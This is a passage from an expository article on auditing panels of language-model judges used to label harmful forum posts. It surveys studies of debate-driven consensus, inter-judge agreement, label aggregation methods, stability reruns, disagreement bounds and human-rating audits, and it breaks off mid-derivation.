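In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues had two or three copies of a model discuss a dilemma for six rounds. The copies rated an action's acceptability from 1 to 7, and each gave a final rating in private. The study tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

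In some dilemmas, a person directly harms someone to help more people, for example by pushing one person to save five. All six models rated this as more acceptable when they were in groups than when they were alone, although GPT-4.1's ratings shifted significantly only in groups of three. Overall, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person to save many, did not change significantly.

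Human groups shift in the same direction. The models' shift shows that copies of one model can all move to a different threshold together, though this is not an error, because none of the ratings is the correct one. The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of reading peers' responses from the effect of reconsidering the question several times.

The reasons for the shift are also unclear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that the groups became more impartial overall, meaning more willing to treat strangers and familiar people alike. But five of their six estimates for individual models are in the opposite direction.

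Hu and Qu's panel became stricter under peer pressure, while these groups became more accepting of harm. An operator therefore can't assume that deliberation will make a panel more cautious.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, collected 3,272 posts from early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. Pairs of models drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated these posts. Each model could blame the poster, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

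When both models in a pair answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of posts. After up to four rounds of debate, they agreed on 83% to 91%. They usually settled on the verdict of the model that changed its verdict less often. GPT-4.1 and Gemini resolved 290 initial disagreements, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 ended with GPT-4.1's original verdict. At least 214 of the 245 disagreements that GPT-4.1 and Claude resolved also ended with GPT-4.1's original verdict.

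GPT-4.1 also cleared the poster most often, in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with 51% to 56% for the other two models. Its tendency to keep its first verdict therefore tended to favour the poster.

Speaking in turn changed which model followed which. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, they agreed in that round only about 40% of the time, even though they agreed on 66% of posts when neither could see the other's answer. Gemini agreed with whichever model spoke before it in about 90% of debates. In a statistical model of all the debates, each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by about nine and the odds that Gemini would by about five, but had almost no effect on Claude.

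When all three models spoke in turn, they reached a consensus on nearly every post, even though Sachdeva and van Nuenen had chosen the posts because human readers disagreed about them. The models' reasons also converged. In two-model debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, the overlap between the values the models cited rose by 30% to 60%. Similar explanations after a discussion are therefore weak evidence that the models reached their verdicts independently.

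The researchers ran each debate only once, and newer models may behave differently. Prompts changed how often the models revised their verdicts, but GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible of the three. The simplest precaution for the forum is to collect and store every judge's verdict before any judge reads another's.

### When models agree more than people do

The AILuminate benchmark already uses a jury of evaluator models, and large labelling projects have built other panels. These projects often collect the models' votes without discussion and report that the models agree with each other more than people do.

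In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) used six models to label nearly 100,000 social media posts about the 2024 US election. Each post could count as conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation, satire, several of these or none. Three crowd workers also labelled each of 1,000 randomly chosen posts.

The paper reports an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 among models and 0.62 among people. Both figures come from the sets of labellers that agreed best, and typical agreement among people was much lower. The table shows average kappas for three of the categories.

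| Category | Two models | Two people | Vote of three models and majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

In each category, the models agree with each other more closely than their vote agrees with people. The models may share an idea of "speculation" that most people don't have, or the crowd workers may have applied the definition inconsistently. The numbers are consistent with both explanations. Because individual workers agreed so little with each other, a majority of three is an unreliable reference, and even an excellent judge would score well below 1 against it.

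The paper also reports that the models, voting together, found up to 90% of the posts that people had labelled as speculation. That figure does not account for false alarms, and individual models labelled between 33% and 59% of all posts as speculation. Using five voting models instead of three slightly lowered agreement with people.

The models' higher agreement doesn't show that their labels are more accurate than people's, because the models could agree closely and still be wrong, like the judges that all react to the word "secret".

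### What a precise definition can fix

Supporters of model labelling reasonably reply that some disagreement among people is avoidable, because short definitions leave boundary cases open and longer ones are hard to remember. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this at the technology company Cisco. They wrote a detailed "constitution" for each category of harm, with required elements, decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long.

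Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) then used the same documents to label whether someone was trying to cause or obtain harm in 392 conversations. For nonviolent crime, the people's labels were not unanimous on 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for the models. The differences for harassment (4.3% against 3.8%) and hate speech (2.3% against 1.4%) are only a few conversations each.

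Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the people gave one label and most of the models gave another. The people had often put a conversation in a neighbouring category without checking whether it also fitted the one they were asked about, or had reacted to harsh words without working through the rules. In these cases, the models applied the written definition more faithfully. However, Berlin and Swanda judged the cases themselves, using definitions they had written.

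On a larger set of real ChatGPT conversations, replacing a short definition of harassment with the full document reduced disagreement about intent between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 from 22.9 to 0.4 per thousand conversations. Some of this drop may have occurred because the full document excludes cases such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI system, leaving fewer conversations to flag and disagree on. For example, two models that each flag 20 conversations per thousand can disagree on up to 40, while two that each flag one can disagree on at most two. Kappa would help to show how much of the improvement comes from a shared understanding.

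Precise definitions are still worth the effort. If the forum prohibits a chatbot from asking users to hide it from their families, "benign" becomes the wrong label for the screenshot, and the operator can count the judges' errors. Berlin and Swanda also use disagreement to improve the definition. When models from different companies disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a section of the document and proposes a change for a person to approve. Such changes raised the F1 score for harassment from 0.47 to 0.65, which still leaves many errors.

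This method can't find a gap that every model fills in the same way. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that disagreement between models may not be enough to reveal rare edge cases.

After the revisions, the three strongest models still disagreed in 191 cases, and most of those in a hand-checked sample were ambiguous. The models cited different parts of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

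Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* that professional annotators can disagree even after careful preparation. Ten annotators tried about 50 items from each of seven labelling tasks and asked about anything unclear, and the researchers then revised the guidelines. Five of them then labelled each of 1,500 items per task. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios to 0.39 for a medical privacy task, the only task that clearly involves a possible harm.

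The same study compared a single model with a panel of three copies plus a fourth that chose between their answers. The single model, reasoning step by step, chose the same label as at least two of the five annotators on 64.1% of items, and the panel did so on 65.4%. When the panel could learn from 200 human-labelled examples per task, the figure rose to 74.7%, a gain about seven times as large as the gain from the extra copies.

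### Harms that are both new and disputed

None of these studies tests deliberation on harms that are both new and disputed. Luo and Laban's manipulation task is closest in subject to the screenshot, but it gives each reply a single correct label, so a verdict that many people would defend can count as an error. The posts in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study were recent and disputed, but they were about blame in everyday conflicts. They also had no correct answer, so nobody can tell whether discussion improved the verdicts.

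*Simulating Ethics* (2025) describes growing interest in moderation panels whose agents have different values, such as safety and free expression. Such a panel could help an operator see why people disagree about a post, if the operator keeps each agent's first verdict and reasons. The panel's final consensus could still depend on which agent responds first or is least likely to change its verdict.

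A direct test would need posts about a harm that appeared after the models' training, and enough human raters to distinguish clear cases from disputed ones. The same model judges would label every post twice, once by voting separately and once after discussion. Researchers could count how many errors discussion corrects on the clear posts, and how often it produces a unanimous verdict on posts the human raters disagree on.

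## Audits that need no human labels

Recruiting enough raters to test a panel takes time, but an operator can run several checks before anyone has labelled a post. These checks compare the panel's verdicts with each other, so they can expose contradictions and verdicts that change for no good reason. They can't show that a stable and consistent panel is right, because its members may all share an error. Shared errors are most likely in a single-model panel.

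### Repeating the run with one thing changed

The simplest audit runs the panel again on the same posts and counts how many final labels change. The operator starts with an exact rerun and then makes one change at a time:

1. Resample, using exactly the same prompts.
2. Paraphrase the instructions without changing their meaning.
3. Reverse the order of the label options. A judge that always picks the first option looks perfectly stable until someone does this.
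4. Change the roles. Handing the lawyer's prompt to a different copy of the same model is only another rerun, so the operator has to write new roles or remove them. In a deliberating panel, the operator can also change who speaks first.
5. Swap the base model and keep every prompt the same.

An exact rerun gives a baseline for how often labels change by chance. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with the randomness setting at zero. An unchanged rerun moved the total score by about one point out of 100, but it changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. A forum that only checks whether its panel flags about the same number of posts each time would miss changes like these.

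Yorke measures the effect of an edit as the share of outcomes that differ between the two setups, minus the average of their rerun rates. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns did. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3%, 19 percentage points more than a rerun, though the total score moved by only 0.18 points. The model swap came from an earlier experiment that ran Gemini only once, so that comparison subtracts only GPT-4.1's rerun rate.

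The invented rates below show how an operator could read such a test. Two single-model panels each label 200 posts, and the table gives the share of final labels that change.

| What the operator changes | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact rerun) | 4% | 4% |
| Wording of the instructions | 6% | 19% |
| Order of the label options | 5% | 9% |
| Roles | 7% | 16% |
| Base model, with the same prompts | 31% | 22% |

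After subtracting the 4% of labels that change even when the setup stays the same, new prompts and roles change 1 to 3% of Panel 1's labels, and a new base model changes 27%. Panel 1's verdicts therefore depend mostly on the base model, and the parent, lawyer and psychologist roles add little. In Panel 2, rewording the instructions changes 15% of labels and a new model changes 18%, so the operator should settle the wording before relying on any label. Small differences mean little in a sample of 200 posts, where 4% is 8 posts and 6% is 12.

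The sources of change also interact, so adding their separate rates doesn't give the total rate of change. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) includes a term for the interaction between prompt and order, alongside the separate effects of prompt, order and repeated calls. In a multilingual test, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the prompting strategy 1.2%, and the interaction between them 5.6%. A prompt that is stable on one base model therefore needs to be tested again on any other.

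In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran the paraphrase test on 25 judges. Each judge assessed every item twice under each of two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Compared with repeating the same prompt, rewording it lowered the agreement between a judge's answers by 5.7 points on true-or-false statements and by 18.1 points on ratings from 1 to 5. A yes-or-no harm label is closer to the true-or-false task.

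A judge can pass this test because its verdicts are erratic. If they already differ across many exact reruns, its agreement can't fall much further, and the subtraction makes its noise look like robustness. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion when a judge gives the same verdict on less than 90% of reruns. Taking a majority over many samples doesn't remove the effect of wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) sampled each of two equivalent prompts 20 times on ten questions, and the majority verdict differed between the prompts on several questions.

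Reruns can help an operator find borderline posts. In Yorke's test, an exact rerun changed 43% of the outcomes that had been ties in a separate run, but only about 5% of those with the clearest margins. Posts that are borderline for the model may still be clear to people, and vice versa.

High stability does not show that a panel's labels are good. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some related instructions, rerun changes fell from 21.2% to 5.6%, but 41.6% of outcomes differed from the original setup, mostly because the judge called more ties. Similar changes could make a forum's panel look more reliable when they had only produced different labels.

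A judge that ignores the safety policy passes the paraphrase test, which only rewrites the policy in equivalent words. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) therefore also relaxes the policy, which should move verdicts mostly from "unsafe" to "safe". A judge that ignores the policy fails this test because its verdicts don't shift in that direction. The forum could add an exception for clearly labelled fiction and check that fictional posts, and few others, become "benign".

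If a post has one correct label and its label changes between two runs under the same rule, at least one of the runs was wrong. An unchanged label is much weaker evidence that both runs were right, because a panel can repeat the same mistake. For example, a single-model panel that reacts to the word "secret" will probably still do so after resampling, paraphrasing, reordering and a change of roles. Swapping the base model can expose the reaction, but only if the new model doesn't share it.

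### The disagreement bound

Disagreement also sets a minimum on how often judges are wrong. When two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question with one correct answer, exactly one of them has made an error. If they differ on 40 of 100 posts, they have made at least 40 errors between them. Their error rates therefore sum to at least 40%, and at least one judge errs on 20% or more. The full relationship is

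error rate of A + error rate of B = D + 2S

where D is the share of posts on which they differ and S is the share on which both are wrong. The operator can see D but not S.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, builds an alarm on this kind of logic. The operator sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any possible answer key would let every judge reach it. If none would, at least one judge is below the minimum. The alarm doesn't assume independence and gives no false positives as long as correct answers exist, but it can't identify the judge at fault. The same logic applies to whole panels. In the invented table, Panel 1 and its replacement differ on 31% of posts, so at least one of them mislabels 15.5% of posts or more.

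The paper's demonstration appears to be mistaken. It compares GPT-4 with the people who created a chatbot benchmark on 25 comparisons, each with three possible answers, and reports that no answer key lets both graders exceed 50% accuracy on every answer. But if the humans' answers were the key, the humans would score 100%, and by the published counts GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4, 10 of 18 and 3 of 3 for the three answers, all above 50%. The alarm should not have gone off. This doesn't affect the argument for yes-or-no labels.

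With three judges, every split vote contains at least one error, so if a panel splits on 30% of posts, its judges have an average error rate of at least 10%. The bound doesn't show whether the majority or the dissenter was wrong.

The alarm can completely miss errors that copies of one model share. If three copies each mislabel the same 30% of posts, D is zero, and so is the lower bound on their error rates.

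When both labels for a disputed post are defensible, two judges can differ without either being wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that an alarm may mean that the test has no correct answers. The forum should therefore check whether its rule settles the disputed posts before it replaces a judge.

### The consistency floor

Copies of a model that always agree with each other can still contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to count some shared errors without labels. They give each model a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one of the claims is true, so two models that accept both have accepted the same false claim. The consistency floor is the share of claim pairs for which both models accept both claims.

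Gorbett and colleagues give an example in which two models judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false one. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true claim. The floor on shared error is therefore 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The researchers call this a flip, and without labels it looks the same as a correct answer.

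The forum could ask each judge, in two separate questions, whether "this message breaks the rule" is true and whether "this message does not break the rule" is true. This check can find errors in a single-model panel that the disagreement bound would miss. If the copies behave identically, the error floor is the rate at which the model contradicts itself, and one copy is enough to measure it. But for the message about a surprise party, the panel that reacts to "secret" would probably call the first statement true and the second false, so the check would miss this shared error.

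In tests on 15 open models and four datasets, the floor certified 71% to 98% of the false claims that two models' outputs both accepted, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer "yes" to everything. After the researchers adjusted the outputs to accept only as many claims as the probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activity), the share fell to between 30% and 78%. For the probes themselves, it ranged from 5% to 77%.

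The lowest figure came from probes trained on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent answers. On a reading-comprehension dataset, both probes flipped the pair in 73% of their shared errors, so the floor certified only 5%. A developer who trains a judge to answer opposites consistently could push the floor towards zero without reducing shared error.

A low floor is therefore not evidence of accuracy. The unlabelled verdicts do give an upper limit on shared error, because shared error can't exceed the share of pairs where both models accept the same claim. But that share also includes every pair both models got right, and its median for the models' outputs ranged from 71% to 94% across the datasets.

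The guarantee also requires exactly one side of each pair to be true. "The message is manipulative" and "the message is affectionate" can both be true, so a judge that accepts both has not made an error. Even a statement and its negation can fail this requirement when people dispute the harm. If "harmful" and "not harmful" are both defensible for the companion-chatbot screenshot, a judge that accepts both may have given the best available answer, but the floor counts it as a mistake. The operator can restore the guarantee by asking instead whether most of the forum's moderators would remove the post.

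### Ranking the verdicts that judges agree on

The floor estimates how many errors two judges share but doesn't identify the errors that leave no contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector for these errors. It uses the internal activity of both models to rank the claims they both accept by how likely each is to be false. Training the detector requires labelled claims, so it is label-free only if it works on content unlike its training data.

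The detector's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random shared error above a random correct agreement, where 0.5 is chance. Within a dataset, the detector scored 0.82 with one kind of probe and 0.73 with the other. Training it on four datasets and testing it on the fifth lowered the scores to 0.64 and 0.66.

The detector's performance declined unevenly when it was applied to kinds of statements it had not trained on. On simple factual statements, the top 10% of its ranking contained 78% of the shared errors when it had trained on similar statements and 38% when it had not. On a set of common misconceptions, 40% of the claims the transferred detector flagged were shared errors, compared with 36% of a random selection. With the first kind of probe, the transferred detector ranked errors worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests, so on a new harm it could direct reviewers away from the mistakes.

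Ranking claims by the uncertainty of the less certain probe worked better on new data, with scores of 0.71 and 0.77, although the probes had been trained on labelled claims. One model's activity was as informative as both models' together. An operator of a single-model panel could therefore use the method, but only with access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services usually don't provide.

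### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among judges, without knowing the correct labels. A program usually starts with the majority labels and estimates how often each judge departs from them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the judges with fewer apparent errors, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

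The method works because independent judges who are often right must also agree often. If judges err independently, and equally often on harmful and benign posts, then for any two of them

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × accuracy of A − 1) × (2 × accuracy of B − 1)

Three judges give three such equations, enough to solve for each judge's accuracy if the judges are better than chance. The table applies these equations to three invented panels.

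| Panel | A and B agree | A and C agree | B and C agree | True accuracy of A, B, C | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 74% | 66% | 62% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| C copies B | 66% | 66% | 100% | 90%, 70%, 70% | 66%, 100%, 100% |
| Three near-copies | 97% | 97% | 97% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 98.5% each |

In the second panel, the method treats the copied votes as independent confirmation, so it rates the best judge as the worst. In the third, which resembles a single-model panel, the estimate measures how closely each copy follows the model's usual verdict, so it would still be 98.5% if the copies were right on only 55% of posts.

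The method can also give wrong estimates for real models. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would accept the same false claim, but the true rate in the models' outputs exceeded that limit in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that if models' errors can depend on each other in any way, Dawid and Skene's approach does not work and an analyst can recover only a range of possible values.

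### Methods that model dependence or skill

One remedy is to estimate how strongly the judges tend to vote together. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give each pair of judges a term for this tendency, which can differ between harmful and benign posts. Their theory shows why this difference could matter. Suppose a large panel votes almost unanimously on harmful posts, usually for "harmful" but sometimes for "benign", and splits more evenly on benign posts. A nearly unanimous "benign" vote then suggests that the post is harmful. A method that assumes independence labels such posts benign, however many judges are on the panel.

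With six judges from four companies, the best version labelled 79% of toxicity comments correctly, compared with 72% for a weighted vote and 69% for a simple majority. The reference label was "toxic" if at least half of the human annotators had called the comment toxic. For about half of the comments, between 25% and 75% of annotators had done so. Some of the gain may therefore come from predicting narrow majorities on disputed comments.

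CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, treats the strongest pattern in the judges' scores as true quality. One version, CARE-SVD, uses the correlations between judges. The other, CARE-Tensor, looks for three groups of judges that are independent of each other once quality and shared bias are accounted for. Zhao and colleagues compared both versions with Dawid and Skene's method, using 11 to 20 small models as judges. The table shows accuracy on two of their tasks.

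| Method | Choosing the safer of two replies | Labelling toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.8% | 69.1% |
| Dawid and Skene | 54.8% | 73.5% |
| CARE-SVD | 69.0% | 77.8% |
| CARE-Tensor | 73.1% | 74.9% |

Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote by 4 points on one task and lost to it by 15 on the other. CARE was safer, but which version of it did better also depended on the task. An operator with no labels would not know which task a new harm resembles. When every panelist is the same model, the strongest pattern they share is that model's usual verdict.

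*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness: a judge may be good at some items and poor at others. A small language model learns to predict the judges' verdicts from each item and estimates how skilled each judge is on that item. The method weights the votes by these estimates. It still assumes that the judges err independently, and the team used 250 labelled examples to choose its settings.

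An earlier version, *SkillAggregation* (2024), reports that with small judge models the method beat a majority vote by 4.9 points on spotting invented facts in dialogue, 1.3 on judging truthfulness and 0.5 on predicting which chatbot reply people preferred. On the preference task, having the judges read each pair in both orders raised the majority vote's accuracy by 2.4 points, so correcting a known bias helped more than learning the judges' skills. In a single-model panel, the copies have much the same skill on any item, so the method would weight them nearly equally and give a result close to a majority vote.

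*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) is closer to the single-model case because it models repeated answers from one model as correlated. Its method can estimate error rates without correct labels if the model accepts one class of items much more often than the other, but it depends more on its statistical assumptions than methods that use a labelled sample. Suppose the forum's model labels posts containing the word "secret" as harmful on 95% of runs, and all other posts as harmful on 5% of runs. The method would find two separate classes and estimate an error rate of about 5%, even if "secret" had nothing to do with harm.

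## Audits that use human ratings and other outside evidence

A panel that wrongly treats the word "secret" as a sign of harm can pass most checks that only compare its verdicts with each other. An operator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as human ratings, to find such an error. Ratings cost money, so the operator has to decide which posts people should rate and how much they can conclude about thousands of verdicts from a few hundred ratings.

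### Sampling unanimous verdicts

An operator can save money by sending people only the posts on which the judges split. Those posts usually have a higher error rate, so reviewing them is a good way to correct individual labels. It is a poor audit, though, because reviewers never see the posts that every judge got wrong in the same way. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous items, and seven copies of one base model could easily be wrong more often.

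The audit therefore also needs a random sample of unanimous verdicts. If people check 300 of them and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce an error-free sample only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). For any error-free sample, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the sample size, so it is 3% for 100 verdicts and 0.1% for 3,000. If people instead find 27 errors in 300, the estimated error rate is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 13%.

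The operator should sample unanimous "benign" and unanimous "harmful" verdicts separately. If only 5% of unanimous verdicts are "harmful", a single sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them, too few to measure false alarms. The operator must also choose the posts at random. Posts that users reported or a moderator found suspicious help find errors, but their error rate doesn't apply to the rest.

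The calculation assumes that the human labels are correct. If they are wrong on 2% of posts, a perfect panel will appear to make about six errors in 300 posts. The bound also applies only to the posts from which the operator drew the sample, so an audit that finds no errors in January doesn't show how reliably the panel will label a harm that first appears in February.

### Correcting a total with a few ratings

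Sometimes an operator needs a total, such as the share of posts that break the rule. Prediction-powered inference combines many model labels with a few human ones to estimate it:

estimate = average panel label on the unrated posts + average of (human label − panel label) on the rated posts

For example, a panel flags 30% of 10,000 posts. People rate a random 300 of them and flag 114, while the panel flagged 90 of the same 300. The gap is 24 posts, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 38%. This correction works even if all the judges make the same mistakes, because it needs only the average gap between the panel and people. It doesn't show which of the other posts have the wrong label.

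The correction comes from a small sample, which limits how many human ratings the method can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if human and model labels have correlation ρ, adding model labels multiplies the effective number of human ratings by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many model labels there are. At a correlation of 0.6, 300 human ratings combined with model labels are equivalent to at most 469 human ratings alone.

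They also proved that this factor can't exceed two when a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, so even the best correction saves at most half the human labels. Their proof covers any yes-or-no label, so it also applies to labels on forum posts. If 90% of posts are benign, a program that labels every post benign is right 90% of the time, and a panel no more accurate than this program saves at most half the human labels. If the panel makes half as many errors as the program, the limit on the factor rises to four.

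A panel can agree closely with people without reducing the number of human ratings an audit needs. Suppose 5% of posts are harmful and a panel flags a random 5%. It agrees with people on 90.5% of posts and flags the right number overall, but its labels have no correlation with theirs, so the audit needs just as many human ratings. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, model labels reduced the number of human ratings needed by a factor of less than two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Earlier studies they reviewed rarely found a gain above 50%.

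*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a rival method, DSL. On average, both came closer to a reference analysis than a small set of expert labels alone did. DSL was usually better but less consistent across datasets. The comparison treated expert labels as the truth and did not test changes of subject matter, which the paper left to future work.

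Prediction-powered inference needs fresh human ratings for new content, because the average gap between model labels and human ratings may have changed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction intended to reuse old ratings. It adjusts a total using the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful items it catches) and specificity (the share of benign items it clears). Its guarantees allow for harm being more or less common in the new content than in the rated content, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

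For instance, a panel has a measured sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 26% of this month's posts, so the corrected estimate of the harmful share is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 20%. Next month, 20% of posts are again harmful, but all of them are of a new kind that the panel catches only half the time. It flags 18% of posts, and the same formula gives 10%, half the true share. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version that allows error rates to differ between groups of outputs. That could help once the operator has recognised the new harm as a separate group and collected some ratings for it.

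### Correcting a shared bias by reweighting

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to reinterpret the judges' scores. Its method, tensor factorisation, learns a small set of numerical features of chatbots and prompts from the judges' scores alone. It then uses the human labels to learn how much weight people give each feature. On three benchmarks of general quality, it predicted human preferences better than methods that used only human labels.

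The team also simulated panels of 20 judges with a common bias and supplied 100 or 400 human labels. When the judges were otherwise diverse, the method did as well as with a reference panel of unrelated judges. This held even when the judges' scores ran opposite to people's views, because the human labels showed which way to read the scores.

The method did worse when the judges were near-copies of each other and mainly measured something unrelated to what people valued. In the worst case, with 400 human labels, the error was about twice that of the reference panel. A single-model panel could easily have both problems. If seven copies of a model respond only to the word "secret", reweighting their scores can't show whether a message isolates someone from her family, because the scores contain no information about that.

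The simulation favours the method because the simulated data come from the same kind of statistical model that the method fits. With a new harm, the features learned from the judges' scores may leave out what makes the content harmful.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Human raters also disagree with each other, so a judge that matches the majority 80% of the time might be better or worse than another person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with individual human raters. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the others. The judge gets a small advantage because it is cheaper, and it passes if it beats at least half of the people by a statistically reliable margin.

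*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. This version repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by at most 10%. About 100 items were often enough, though yes-or-no labels need more. In the main test of 18 models, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed.

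The team checked these decisions against a set of images with known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Harm labels are a harder case, with agreement among people of only 0.20 on 300 conversations from the smaller DICES sample. Replacing one human label with a model's label lowered agreement to between 0.06 and 0.16 for ten of the eleven models and raised it to 0.22 for Gemma 3 12B.

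Human agreement is likely to be low on a new and disputed harm. Low agreement makes the original test harder to pass, because the comparison becomes too noisy. In the newer test, the permitted loss grows with disagreement, so even a model that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the newer test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and DICES barely meets that standard.

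Passing also doesn't mean that the judge reflects minority views. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under their main test for categories, the ideal judge always gives the majority label. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three ratings per item from every group. Another variant rejects judges that make the labels more consistent than people's, since this can hide real disagreement.

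### Escalation by confidence

An operator could also let the panel decide only when it is confident and send the remaining posts to people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) give a way to choose the confidence threshold. People label a calibration set, usually 500 items. Starting with the strictest threshold, the method calculates an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on items above that threshold. It keeps lowering the threshold as long as the bound stays within the operator's limit.

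Suppose 300 of 500 calibration posts are above a threshold, and the panel disagrees with people on 15 of those 300. The observed disagreement rate is 5%, but the 90% upper bound is about 7%, so the operator can promise 93% agreement, not 95%.

To measure confidence, the team prompted one model up to five times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and averaged the probabilities it gave each answer. This is much like a single-model panel, except that human labels determine how much weight its agreement gets. A cheap model judged each item first and passed uncertain ones to stronger models. If no model was confident, the item got no verdict.

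The target was 85% agreement with people on comparisons of chatbot answers. The method met it in 91% of 1,000 trials while judging 63% of the items. When GPT-4 judged every item, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. The method's uncertainty partly tracked real disagreement among people. On the items it left unjudged, an average of 82% of raters chose the majority answer, compared with 90% on the others.

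The guarantee assumes that calibration items and later items come from the same source. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. A new harm is a bigger change than a new chatbot. If a tenth of the forum's confident verdicts concern a new harm and half of those are wrong, while the rest keep a 5% error rate, the overall error rate rises to 9.5%. These extra errors don't trigger a review because the panel is still confident in its verdicts.

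The method also assumes that verdicts disagree with people less often as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this may not hold in practice and trains a separate model to estimate confidence. Using the majority label as the target creates a further problem for disputed harms. A confident verdict that matches an 11-to-9 majority counts as a success, so the operator could meet the guarantee while hiding the dispute.

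### Using two anchors

A mistake in a single anchor looks like a mistake that all the judges share, so noisy human ratings can make a good panel look bad. Afrin and Shihab show how a second anchor can remove this effect.

Let e be the panel's error on a post, and let a₁ and a₂ be the errors of two anchors. The panel differs from the first anchor by e − a₁ and from the second by e − a₂. If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the first difference is Var(e) + Var(a₁), which overstates the panel's error. Multiplying the two differences and averaging over posts, after subtracting their means, gives their covariance:

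Cov(e − a₁, e − a₂) = Var(e) − Cov(e, a₁) − Cov(e, a₂) + Cov(a₁, a₂)

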